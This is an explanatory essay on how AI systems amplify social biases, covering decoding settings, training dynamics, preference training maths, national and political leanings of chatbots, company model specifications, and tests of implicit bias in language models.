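In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), Che, Haque and colleagues had language models write stories about people in 60 occupations. In Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, always choosing the most likely word raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But an average can hide larger changes within occupations. For example, women might be the protagonists in 70% of stories for half the occupations and 30% for the other half. Always choosing the more likely gender would change those shares to 100% and 0%,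 but the average would stay at 50%.

They mainly studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One of them, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that a story's manager would be a woman, but with its default settings it wrote a female manager in 21% of stories. The researchers traced the difference to how LLaDA decides which blanks to fill first. At each step it draws a word for every blank and keeps the words that had the highest probability. If it draws "she" where "he" was more likely, it will probably discard the word and draw again. This multiplies the odds in favour of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% share for the less likely option to 22%.

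That can't explain the managers, because the likelier option there was a woman. The order of writing also has an effect, because LLaDA fills in the parts it predicts with most confidence before it reaches the first pronoun, and those parts tend to set up a story about a man. On prompts (the instructions that start each story) where the two sexes were about equally likely, the share of stories about men rose from 55% when the model filled one blank at a time to 80% when it filled four. Filling more blanks at once is faster, so a developer could make the stories more male just by speeding up the output. Raising the temperature hardly helped, but drawing the protagonist's sex at random from the model's own probabilities before writing the story avoided both problems.

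Image generators are just as sensitive to their settings. They typically start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of trained models without changing their weights. One model was trained on faces where the young people were mostly women and the old people mostly men. Its pictures were less biased than the data when the prompt had a weak influence and the number of steps was small, and more biased than the data when the prompt had a strong influence. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women's share fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality soon stopped improving, but the bias kept growing. Roos and colleagues suspect that fewer, larger steps cause small errors that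 allow rarer pictures to appear, though they haven't shown this.

In all these cases the developer can change the bias without altering the data or retraining the model. A bias figure published without the settings that produced it is therefore hard to interpret.

### Cues that are easier to spot than the answer

Amplification can also arise during training, when a person's group is easier to recognise than whatever the model is supposed to predict. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested this with artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They took collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, and randomly assigned half of the categories to a positive class and half to a negative one. They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted pictures formed one group and normal pictures the other.

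Whether a picture is inverted has nothing to do with what it shows, but the researchers could control how strongly the two were correlated by inverting a share ½ − *ε* of the positive pictures and ½ + *ε* of the negative ones. At *ε* = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. A model could tell whether a picture was inverted with 96 to 100% accuracy, so inversion was much easier to recognize than the class.

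The models did not amplify bias when the data had none (*ε* = 0) or when the bias was already complete (*ε* = ½). In between, they consistently exaggerated the link. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models got the typical pictures right and the untypical ones wrong, because relying on inversion was the fastest way to reduce the error. As they learned to recognise the objects, amplification declined, though it rose slightly again towards the end of training.

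Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the roles, so that the models had to say whether a picture was inverted, and what it showed became the group. Early in training, the models dampened the bias. The researchers also blended two pictures, one giving the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture.

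Medium-sized models amplified bias least, and both smaller and larger ones amplified it more. Small models probably have to rely on easy cues. Large models can also learn difficult cues, but they may still use the easy ones to become more confident, which lowers the training error further. The setting that gave the highest accuracy didn't always give the least amplification. For example, with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, accuracy was highest at 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

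Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. Models trained on very small datasets also amplified bias less, apparently because they learned too little to pick up the bias at all. A low amplification score is therefore a good sign only if the model is also accurate.

These experiments give convincing evidence of cause because the researchers controlled everything except the training. But they covered only two classes and two groups of pictures, and real cues are rarely so clear-cut. A developer can still use the principle to guess where to look for bias. For example, a first name at the top of an application is much easier for a model to pick up than the quality of the work described below it.

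### Why small groups come last

A small group can also lose out because training reaches it late. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, worked out the mathematics. They split the model's average error *L* into the part that comes from the majority's examples and the part that comes from the minority's:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*₁(*θ*) + *L*₀(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient ∇*L*, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and ∇*L* = ∇*L*₁ + ∇*L*₀. If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, ∇*L*₀ is usually tiny by comparison. Training then follows nearly the same path as it would if the minority didn't exist. That path leads towards a point where ∇*L*₁ = 0, which the researchers call a stereotypical predictor. A point where ∇*L* = 0, so that the model has settled on all the data,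 is a representative predictor.

Under certain conditions, they prove, each stereotypical predictor has a representative one close by, at a distance of at most 4*τ*/*δ*. Here *τ* is a ceiling on how steep and how curved the minority's error can be, and *δ* is a floor on how curved the majority's error is near its flat points. The smaller the minority's contribution, the closer together the two predictors are. That sounds harmless, but at the stereotypical predictor the majority's gradient is zero, and only the minority's is left to move the weights. The steps become very small just when the model has begun to learn about the minority. Shrinking the remaining distance to a fraction *ε* of what it was takes a training time of at least

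(1/Λ) × log(1/*ε*),

where Λ is the greatest curvature of *L*.

A version of their simplest example has a single weight *x*, with a majority error of *x*²/2 and a minority error of 0.03(*x* − 1)²/2. The best value is *x* = 0 for the majority and *x* = 1 for the minority. With a typical step size of 0.01, training takes about 445 steps to get 99% of the way from the stereotypical predictor to the representative one. But the representative predictor is only *x* = 0.03/1.03 ≈ 0.029, which still suits the majority almost perfectly even though it is fitted to everyone's data. Longer training can help a minority only if the model has enough weights to serve both groups.

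In one experiment, researchers used pictures of two kinds, one making up about 3% of the data. They first trained a model on the majority alone, then added the minority and continued until the weights had nearly stopped approaching their final values. The second stage took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the training data) and changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size.

The figure of 469 epochs applies to an unlucky start, since the researchers deliberately began from a stereotypical predictor. From a random start, a model reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 epochs and 99% on the minority after 140. The delay varied a lot between datasets. For satellite pictures with a 3% minority of bluish images, reaching 90% accuracy on the minority took 45% longer than reaching it overall. For census data with a 3% minority of high-income women, it took 416% longer. Larger models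 generally had shorter delays. Most of these results measure accuracy on the training examples, so they don't show that a model will do equally well on new members of the minority.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated scoring of short written answers from the California Science Test, which human raters mark 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. A language model trained on a small sample for each of five questions widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students on every question. The increase was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4 to 9.0% of the original gap.

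A little algebra shows which mistakes were responsible:

amplification = (FP₁ − FP₀) + (FN₀ − FN₁).

FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top mark, and FN is the share that it wrongly lowers from the top mark. The subscript 0 stands for English learners and 1 for everyone else. The gap widens if the model wrongly raises a larger share of everyone else's answers or wrongly lowers a larger share of English learners' answers.

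Wang and colleagues argue that the model was trained on too few excellent answers by English learners, and so learned to treat fluent English as a sign of scientific knowledge. To test a remedy, they had GPT-4o rewrite fluent students' top answers in the style of English learners, and added 20 of these per question. Amplification fell on four questions and rose slightly on the fifth, from 0.0156 to 0.0170. Adding 20 real answers by learners instead gave the same 0.0170 on that question and hardly helped on another, so a shortage of examples may not be the whole cause. The model also gives each answer its most likely mark, which disadvantages a group that rarely gets the top mark.

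### When the prompts don't match the data

Studies like these support the claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that language models usually exaggerate human biases. But Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how easily the comparison can go wrong. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they also took 500 training images whose captions mentioned it. They measured amplification as

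|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training images. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 points further from an even split.

About 60% of the captions contained a word indicating the person's sex, which the prompts left out. People used such words more when the sex was unusual for the job, which is the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described. Among images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that indicated the person's sex, compared with 30% of those showing men. If 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men will have captions that don't mention their sex, so women make up only 10% of that group. A model that has learned its data perfectly should therefore show a woman 10% of the time when someone asks for "a mechanic", even though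 20% of its pictures of mechanics show women.

Captions also used some job titles more broadly than the prompts did. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a local association, but the generated presidents looked like heads of state. To address this, the researchers used embeddings to select the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt.

| Training images used for comparison | Apparent amplification |
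|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without words for sex | 8.66 points |
| Captions most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Captions like the prompt and without words for sex | 4.35 points |

They also reversed the comparison, using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, and to 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention sex. Both figures were still statistically distinguishable from zero.

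Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining 4.35 points of amplification, and the amount varied widely between prompts. It fell to 1.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero, for "a photo of the face of" someone, but was still 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" someone. Some of the remainder may come from subtler differences in wording, and some from CLIP, the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts, whose training data are secret. The matching could also understate amplification, because embeddings that contain stereotypes might lead it to select stereotyped captions.

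This finding doesn't make the pictures more balanced for a person typing a short prompt, but it does affect how to fix them. If the model has correctly learned which pictures go with unmarked captions, a developer should rewrite the captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, before blaming the training method. The finding also doesn't undo the results for classifiers, which were trained and tested on photographs from the same source and needed no written prompt.

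A larger study supports the view that data explain much of the bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent sex of people in about 108 million images, then counted how often women and men appeared alongside particular words in captions. A straight-line formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The models may still amplify bias, since a straight line would fit equally well if a model doubled every bias in its data.

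### How to measure amplification

The following procedure avoids the mismatched comparison and separates what the model learned from what its settings added.

1. Choose the group, the task and the direction. For a story generator, the question might be how often an engineer is a woman.
2. Find the training examples that resemble what users will type. Leave out those that announce the answer, such as "a female engineer". For a classifier, use new examples from the same source as the training data.
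3. Identify people's sex in the data and in the outputs by the same method, and check a sample by hand. If the two methods differ, their errors can look like amplification.
4. Measure the model's learned probabilities before any sharpening. For an ordinary language model, this means generating text at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely words.
5. Measure the outputs again with the settings that users will get.
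6. Use several prompts, and give the result for each group and task before any average. For a classifier, also check whether it predicts one group too often overall.
7. Train the model more than once if possible, and publish the margin of error. Wang and Russakovsky found that bias scores can vary greatly between training runs that are equally accurate, and that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave no error bars.

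The results for a story generator might look like this, with invented figures:

| What the developer measured | Women among engineers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All training passages about engineers | 40% | |
| Passages that resemble the prompts | 30% | −10 points |
| Stories at temperature 1 | 28% | −2 points |
| Stories at temperature 0.5, as in the product | 13% | −15 points |

Training accounts for at most two of the 27 points of apparent amplification between the top and bottom rows. Using the wrong passages accounts for ten, and the temperature for 15. With 1,000 stories, chance makes the 28% uncertain by nearly three points either way, so training may have added nothing. The developer can change the temperature right away, whereas narrowing the margin to one point would take about 7,700 stories.

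## Training on human preferences and company policies

A low temperature enlarges a majority each time a model writes something. Preference training can enlarge one permanently, because it changes the model's weights. Here the majority comes from the annotators' preferences or the company's rules. Developers also shape a chatbot's manners and its answers to political questions at this stage, so it is the natural place to look for designers' influence.

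### How 60% becomes 98%

Preference training usually has three steps. First, a model that can already answer questions produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and an annotator says which is best.

Second, the developer trains a reward model on those choices. The usual formula, which Elle (2025) sets out in *Reward Model Perspectives*, dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a reward *r*, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

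P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Training adjusts the rewards until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only the gap between rewards matters, because the odds in favour of A equal exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Third, the developer trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. Left unchecked, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the old probability of answer A *p*₀ and the new one *p*. With only two possible answers, training maximises

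*p* *r*(A) + (1 − *p*) *r*(B) − *β* [*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket measures how far the model has moved and is zero if it hasn't moved at all, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in *p* makes no difference, which requires

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = *β* [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))].

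Rearranging gives new odds = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*β*). For any number of answers, the new probability of each is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/*β*).

With *β* = 0.1, a gap of ln 1.5 multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so two answers that began at 50/50 end at about 98/2.

| *β* | Final share of A, starting from 50% | Final share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
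| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

If the model starts with A and B equally likely, this is the temperature formula applied to the raters' split, with *β* in place of *T*. The result is also very sensitive to who the raters are. Suppose 45% of the public and 55% of the raters prefer A. At *β* = 0.1, training on the public's choices would give A a share of 12%, while training on the raters' choices would give it 88%.

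The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the maximum. Real training often stops sooner, so the model gives the minority's answer more often than calculated. Developers may also rescale the rewards, so a *β* of 0.1 can have different effects in different systems.

A more serious assumption is that one reward can represent everyone's preferences. A 60/40 split between answers A and B could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A and sometimes picks B, in which case giving everyone A would do little harm. It could also mean that 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B, in which case training nearly eliminates the answer that 40% want. The comparisons look identical in both cases. They also don't record how strongly people feel, so a mild preference counts as much as deep offence.

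As with voting, the sharpening is useful when most raters are right about a fact, but it isn't clearly desirable when they disagree about a moral question such as abortion.

### What changes when other people rate

Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistency using repeated ratings from the PRISM dataset, which was made to show how much depends on the choice of raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023 about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample was broader than usual but still mostly White, Western and educated, and all participants spoke English.

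The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject. One model did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could ask about anything, while another did the reverse.

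Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They randomly selected up to 100 people, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. In the American sample, a group of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than a mixed group did. A group of 100 White people appeared to choose worse than a mixed group for people who weren't White but slightly better for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White group.

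No choice of model would have pleased most people. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared it with three others, against 25% by chance. The models all date from 2023, and people may agree more about newer ones, but the simulation concerns the method of choosing, which hasn't gone out of date.

### Whose opinions earn high rewards

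Two studies presented at the 2025 EMNLP conference, a large meeting on language processing, looked for the same problem inside finished reward models.

Elle had seven openly available reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into shares to compare with the shares of respondents who chose each answer. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model. On questions built from PRISM, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups that the models matched best were largely the same, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the models' rankings of groups. The models came closest to the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

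I would be cautious about reading this as a political leaning.

A reward model whose scores barely differ will seem to give every answer an equal share, which matches the groups whose members disagree most. Elle also argues that reward models that rank answers the same way would train identical language models. By the formula above, this holds only when *β* is close to zero, because otherwise the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

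In one test of the same reward models, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The text gives no evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Several models gave the highest reward to stereotyped answers on questions of this kind, though the stereotypes differed between models.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used participants' choices in PRISM instead of survey answers. For each of nine reward models, they counted how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant. The figures below are the gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

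| Participants grouped by | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |

When there are many groups and some are tiny, the gap between the highest and lowest will look large by chance, which probably inflates the figures for religion. Even so, the differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, and those by location and religion for eight. Li and colleagues suspect that the companies hired most of their annotators in a few regions where English is common and wages are low. Two reward models built on the same base model with different preference data had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points, which is some evidence that the preference data matter.

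### A test for leaking nationality

Raters might pass on their opinions even when they rate conversations that have nothing to do with those opinions. *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with PRISM. It used only conversations on ordinary subjects, excluding those in which participants were told to discuss values or controversies. The study trained four copies of a small Qwen model, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy was trained on about 600 pairs of answers that raters in that country had scored differently. The copies then answered questions from international opinion surveys.

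If the raters' nationality had shaped the copies' answers, each copy should have best matched opinion in its own raters' country, but none did so reliably. All four were closest to American and British opinion, and the copy trained on British ratings matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the copy trained on Chilean ratings did.

The copies differed slightly in style. The one trained on American ratings used more colons, and the British one included more questions. But a classifier could tell their texts apart with only 52.7% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American".

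This is weak evidence against leakage in general, because the model had only half a billion weights, 600 pairs is very little data, and Qwen's existing biases could have hidden a small effect. The result does suggest that a few hundred ratings of recipes and travel tips won't give a model its raters' political views.

### Keeping minority views

The simplest way to preserve minority views is to use a larger *β*. At *β* = 1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will match the raters' split afterwards. But the same setting makes preference training less effective for all its other purposes. If 90% of raters reject an abusive answer, the model would still give it 10% of the time.

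Another approach is to ask more kinds of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared answers according to their own opinions, not a company's guidelines. This makes the measured split more representative, but a single reward model can still turn 60% into 98%.

Separate reward models might serve people in different countries better than a single one. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the PRISM dataset to build one for each of several countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A Chilean user would then get answers that suit most Chileans, but if Chileans were split 60 to 40 on a question, the minority would still get answers they don't prefer.

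Li and colleagues add a penalty to the reward model's training that encourages equal scores for answers typical of different groups, and report that this reduces the disparities. When two answers earn equal rewards, however, the formula keeps them in the same proportion as in the starting model. The method can therefore stop preference training from adding a bias, but it can't remove one the starting model already had. Telling a reward model in the prompt which group to consider takes even less effort, but Elle found no evidence that it overcomes the model's biases.

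### Models from different countries

Preference training depends on designers as well as raters, because designers choose the raters, the prompts and the rules. If the designers' views affect the result, models from different companies and countries should differ.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for such differences in how models describe people. They asked each of 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Models often change their answers to political questionnaires when the wording changes, and the researchers avoided this weakness by starting with a question like one an ordinary user might ask.

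The largest differences were unsurprising. American models writing in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language also had a separate effect, since the same model could give different assessments in Russian and in English.

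Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more like Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini. In China, Baidu's model leaned further towards Chinese and Russian positions than Alibaba's did.

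The study's title overstates what its method can show. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure what anyone at these companies believes, and they say they didn't identify the causes. A Chinese company may collect more Chinese text, hire Chinese annotators, follow a written policy, or do all three. The differences between languages suggest that the text is part of the cause.

### Before and after tuning

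Researchers can separate the effects of the training text from those of later stages by comparing a base model with the chat model the same company made from it. All the training between the two, including preference training, is called post-training.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison in May for seven pairs of fairly small models. The researchers wrote short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a country's military aircraft strays into the other's airspace and the other shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the order of the countries to cancel any tendency to pick the first. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 stories for which models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions.

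They measured the model's preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it would side with China over the other country. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results for the Chinese models, with questions in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
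| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction one might expect from where their developers are based.

Qwen's change is far too large to be due to chance. Its odds of siding with China rose about 21-fold, from slightly below even to 18 to 1. The general pattern is much less certain. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts puts the probability at about one in 30, but Qwen's shift accounts for a good deal of that result. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen clearly favoured China.

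"Towards the developer's region" also overstates the Western results, since a model that moves against China doesn't necessarily favour its developer's own country. Mistral's chat model was biased against France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when the researchers translated the stories into French (+0.45).

### Intent and the limits of forced choices

The experiment can't show that Alibaba meant to make Qwen favour China. Bladon and Bent point out that companies reveal too little for outsiders to tell which part of post-training was responsible, and that training for another purpose, such as helpfulness, could have changed which countries the model favours as a side effect.

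Under the formula for preference training, a small bias among raters could produce a large bias in a model, even without an order from management. At *β* = 0.1, a shift of 3.06 in the log-odds needs a reward gap of only 0.306, which corresponds to 58% of raters preferring the answer that favours China. Nobody outside the company knows whether Qwen's training resembled this.

The title's contrast between humans and data is also misleading because the finding is about when the bias appears, and both stages of training involve people and data. Post-training uses example answers and ratings as data, and people wrote much of the text that base models learn from.

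Even that depends on the test. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so a neutral score might mean that it has no preference or that the question failed to reveal one. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, which makes its score almost meaningless. Qwen's base model gave them 99.8%, so the comparison is more reliable for Qwen, although Bladon and Bent accept that the model could still have a hidden preference.

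Forcing a chat model to answer immediately can also give misleading results. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning first, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China barely more than half the time. GLM's score fell from −0.10 to −2.47, so a model that had looked neutral showed a strong bias against its developer's country. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible removed roughly half of its bias. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which used similar questions, also found that results varied with the prompt and the pair of countries.

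However, the bias didn't come only from remembered facts about China, because when Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. They left out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, on which Chinese companies probably have the firmest policies, so the test may miss the clearest cases of deliberate design. A better experiment would use a model whose developer publishes copies from each stage of post-training, and look for the stage at which the preference appears.

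### Written policies

OpenAI states some of its intentions in its Model Spec of October 2026, which names five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, application developers give directions within those, and users give directions within the limits set by both. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", which leaves open whose norms apply when a user and the people affected come from different places.

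Anthropic has a comparable document for its model Claude, called a constitution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. He considers the new Model Spec much like the old one and thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat passages about loving humanity as mere style and remove them. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. This matters for bias because designers and annotators have to rely on their own judgment in hard cases that the document doesn't settle.

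A written policy can enter training through the instructions to annotators. Another model can also replace the annotators and use the policy to decide which of two answers is better. That makes the designers' choices easier to inspect, but it doesn't protect minority views. A model that applies one rule consistently will pick the same answer nearly every time, so if 40% of people would have preferred the other answer, their preference will barely appear in the data.

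OpenAI compared its policy, the Model Spec, with the public's preferences. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to the policy. The company acknowledges that the policy leaves a lot open to interpretation, so the ranking depends partly on which model is used, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the policy. Agreement between the two rankings could therefore mean that the policy matches public opinion, or that the model had already learned what people like.

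OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Model Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Reuters report.

### Demands for political neutrality

In July 2025 the Trump administration barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required the systems that agencies buy to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. These two requirements can conflict. If one party makes a false claim about vaccines or crime, a model cannot both report the facts and treat the parties alike.

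Some evidence supports critics who say that chatbots lean left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models a standard political questionnaire in 14 languages, rewording each statement 11 times to check that the answers were stable. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, though the results varied considerably between languages and model families. But a model that gives left-wing answers when asked for its opinion won't necessarily slant a news summary the same way.

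OpenAI wrote its own test of about 500 questions on subjects from American party platforms and other contested issues, with five versions of each question, ranging from a charged conservative wording to a charged liberal one. This resembles a paired test, with the user's politics as the cue. OpenAI says its goal is for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction, because people will use it to learn only if they trust it to be objective.

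An article excerpted in Briefly objects that OpenAI never defines bias. OpenAI's test mostly checks whether ChatGPT expresses political opinions of its own, echoes a user's emotional language, or covers only one side. These checks are reasonable, but they concern the model's manner, and a calm, balanced-sounding answer can still be wrong. The questions also come from American politics, and an answer halfway between Republicans and Democrats on health care could be well to one side of the debate in France.

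In January 2025, OpenAI also edited a policy paper to remove a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default." The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports that the company said it was streamlining the document and that objectivity remained a goal.

Buyl and colleagues reject neutrality as a goal. They argue that every culture has a different idea of what is neutral, so a law that enforces neutrality lets whoever is in power define it. They would prefer that companies disclose the choices that affect a model's politics and that governments prevent one or two models from dominating. But diversity among models helps only people who use more than one or know how the one they use leans, and it does not help someone whose employer or school has picked a single chatbot.

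Part of the dispute is resolved once the people involved specify which standard they are using. A company can promise that its model will help equally with an essay for gun control and one against it, and outsiders can check that with paired tests. It can't also promise to match public opinion, which differs by country, or to give false claims as much room as true ones. A good score on direct political questions doesn't establish how the model behaves elsewhere, because tuning can hide a bias when the model is asked directly but leave it in place for everything else.

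## Testing a finished model and tracing where its biases came from

People who check a finished chatbot for bias usually can't see its training data or the ratings that shaped it, so they have to judge it by its answers. They can ask it directly about a group, look for associations that it doesn't state, or have it make decisions about people who differ only in a detail that signals their group. A chatbot can do well on the direct questions and still do badly on the other two tests.

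### Direct questions and word associations

By early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 looked almost free of bias when tested with direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it questions from a standard test. One might ask which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. When the text given with a question didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Companies know about such questions and may train their models on similar ones, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

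Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other chat models a version of the implicit association test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is

bias = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and gave "boy" seven, five of them sciences. That scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another reply it wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words and "white" after all eight pleasant ones, which scores 1, the maximum. Across the eight models, the answers leaned towards 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, which concerned race, gender, religion and health.

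These scores are easy to overinterpret. The test forces a choice, so a model that leans only slightly towards one label can still pick it for every word, which is another case of sharpening. "Black" also has unpleasant meanings unrelated to people, as in "a black mood", and the effect was smaller when the test used names of African origin. A model must also have learned a stereotype to detect it in somebody else's writing. Bai and colleagues therefore don't necessarily want a model to score zero, and they treat a high score as a sign that someone should look at the model's decisions.

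For their own test of decisions, the researchers had each model write short profiles of two people and then assign each person a role. For example, GPT-4 invented a married couple, Julia and Ben, and had to decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The eight models' decisions again leaned towards 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word associations did.

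In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. That may overstate how well one test predicts the other, because GPT-4 took both tests in the same prompt and could have matched its decision to the words it had just written. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in ten models, between their associations and discriminatory choices in medical cases.

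### Counting the steps of reasoning

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for an equivalent of the human test's response times in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They told each model which pairing to use, such as men with family and women with career, gave it a name to sort, and counted the tokens (short pieces of text) in its reasoning. In their illustration, sorting "Steve" took 64 tokens when men were paired with career and 192 when men were paired with family.

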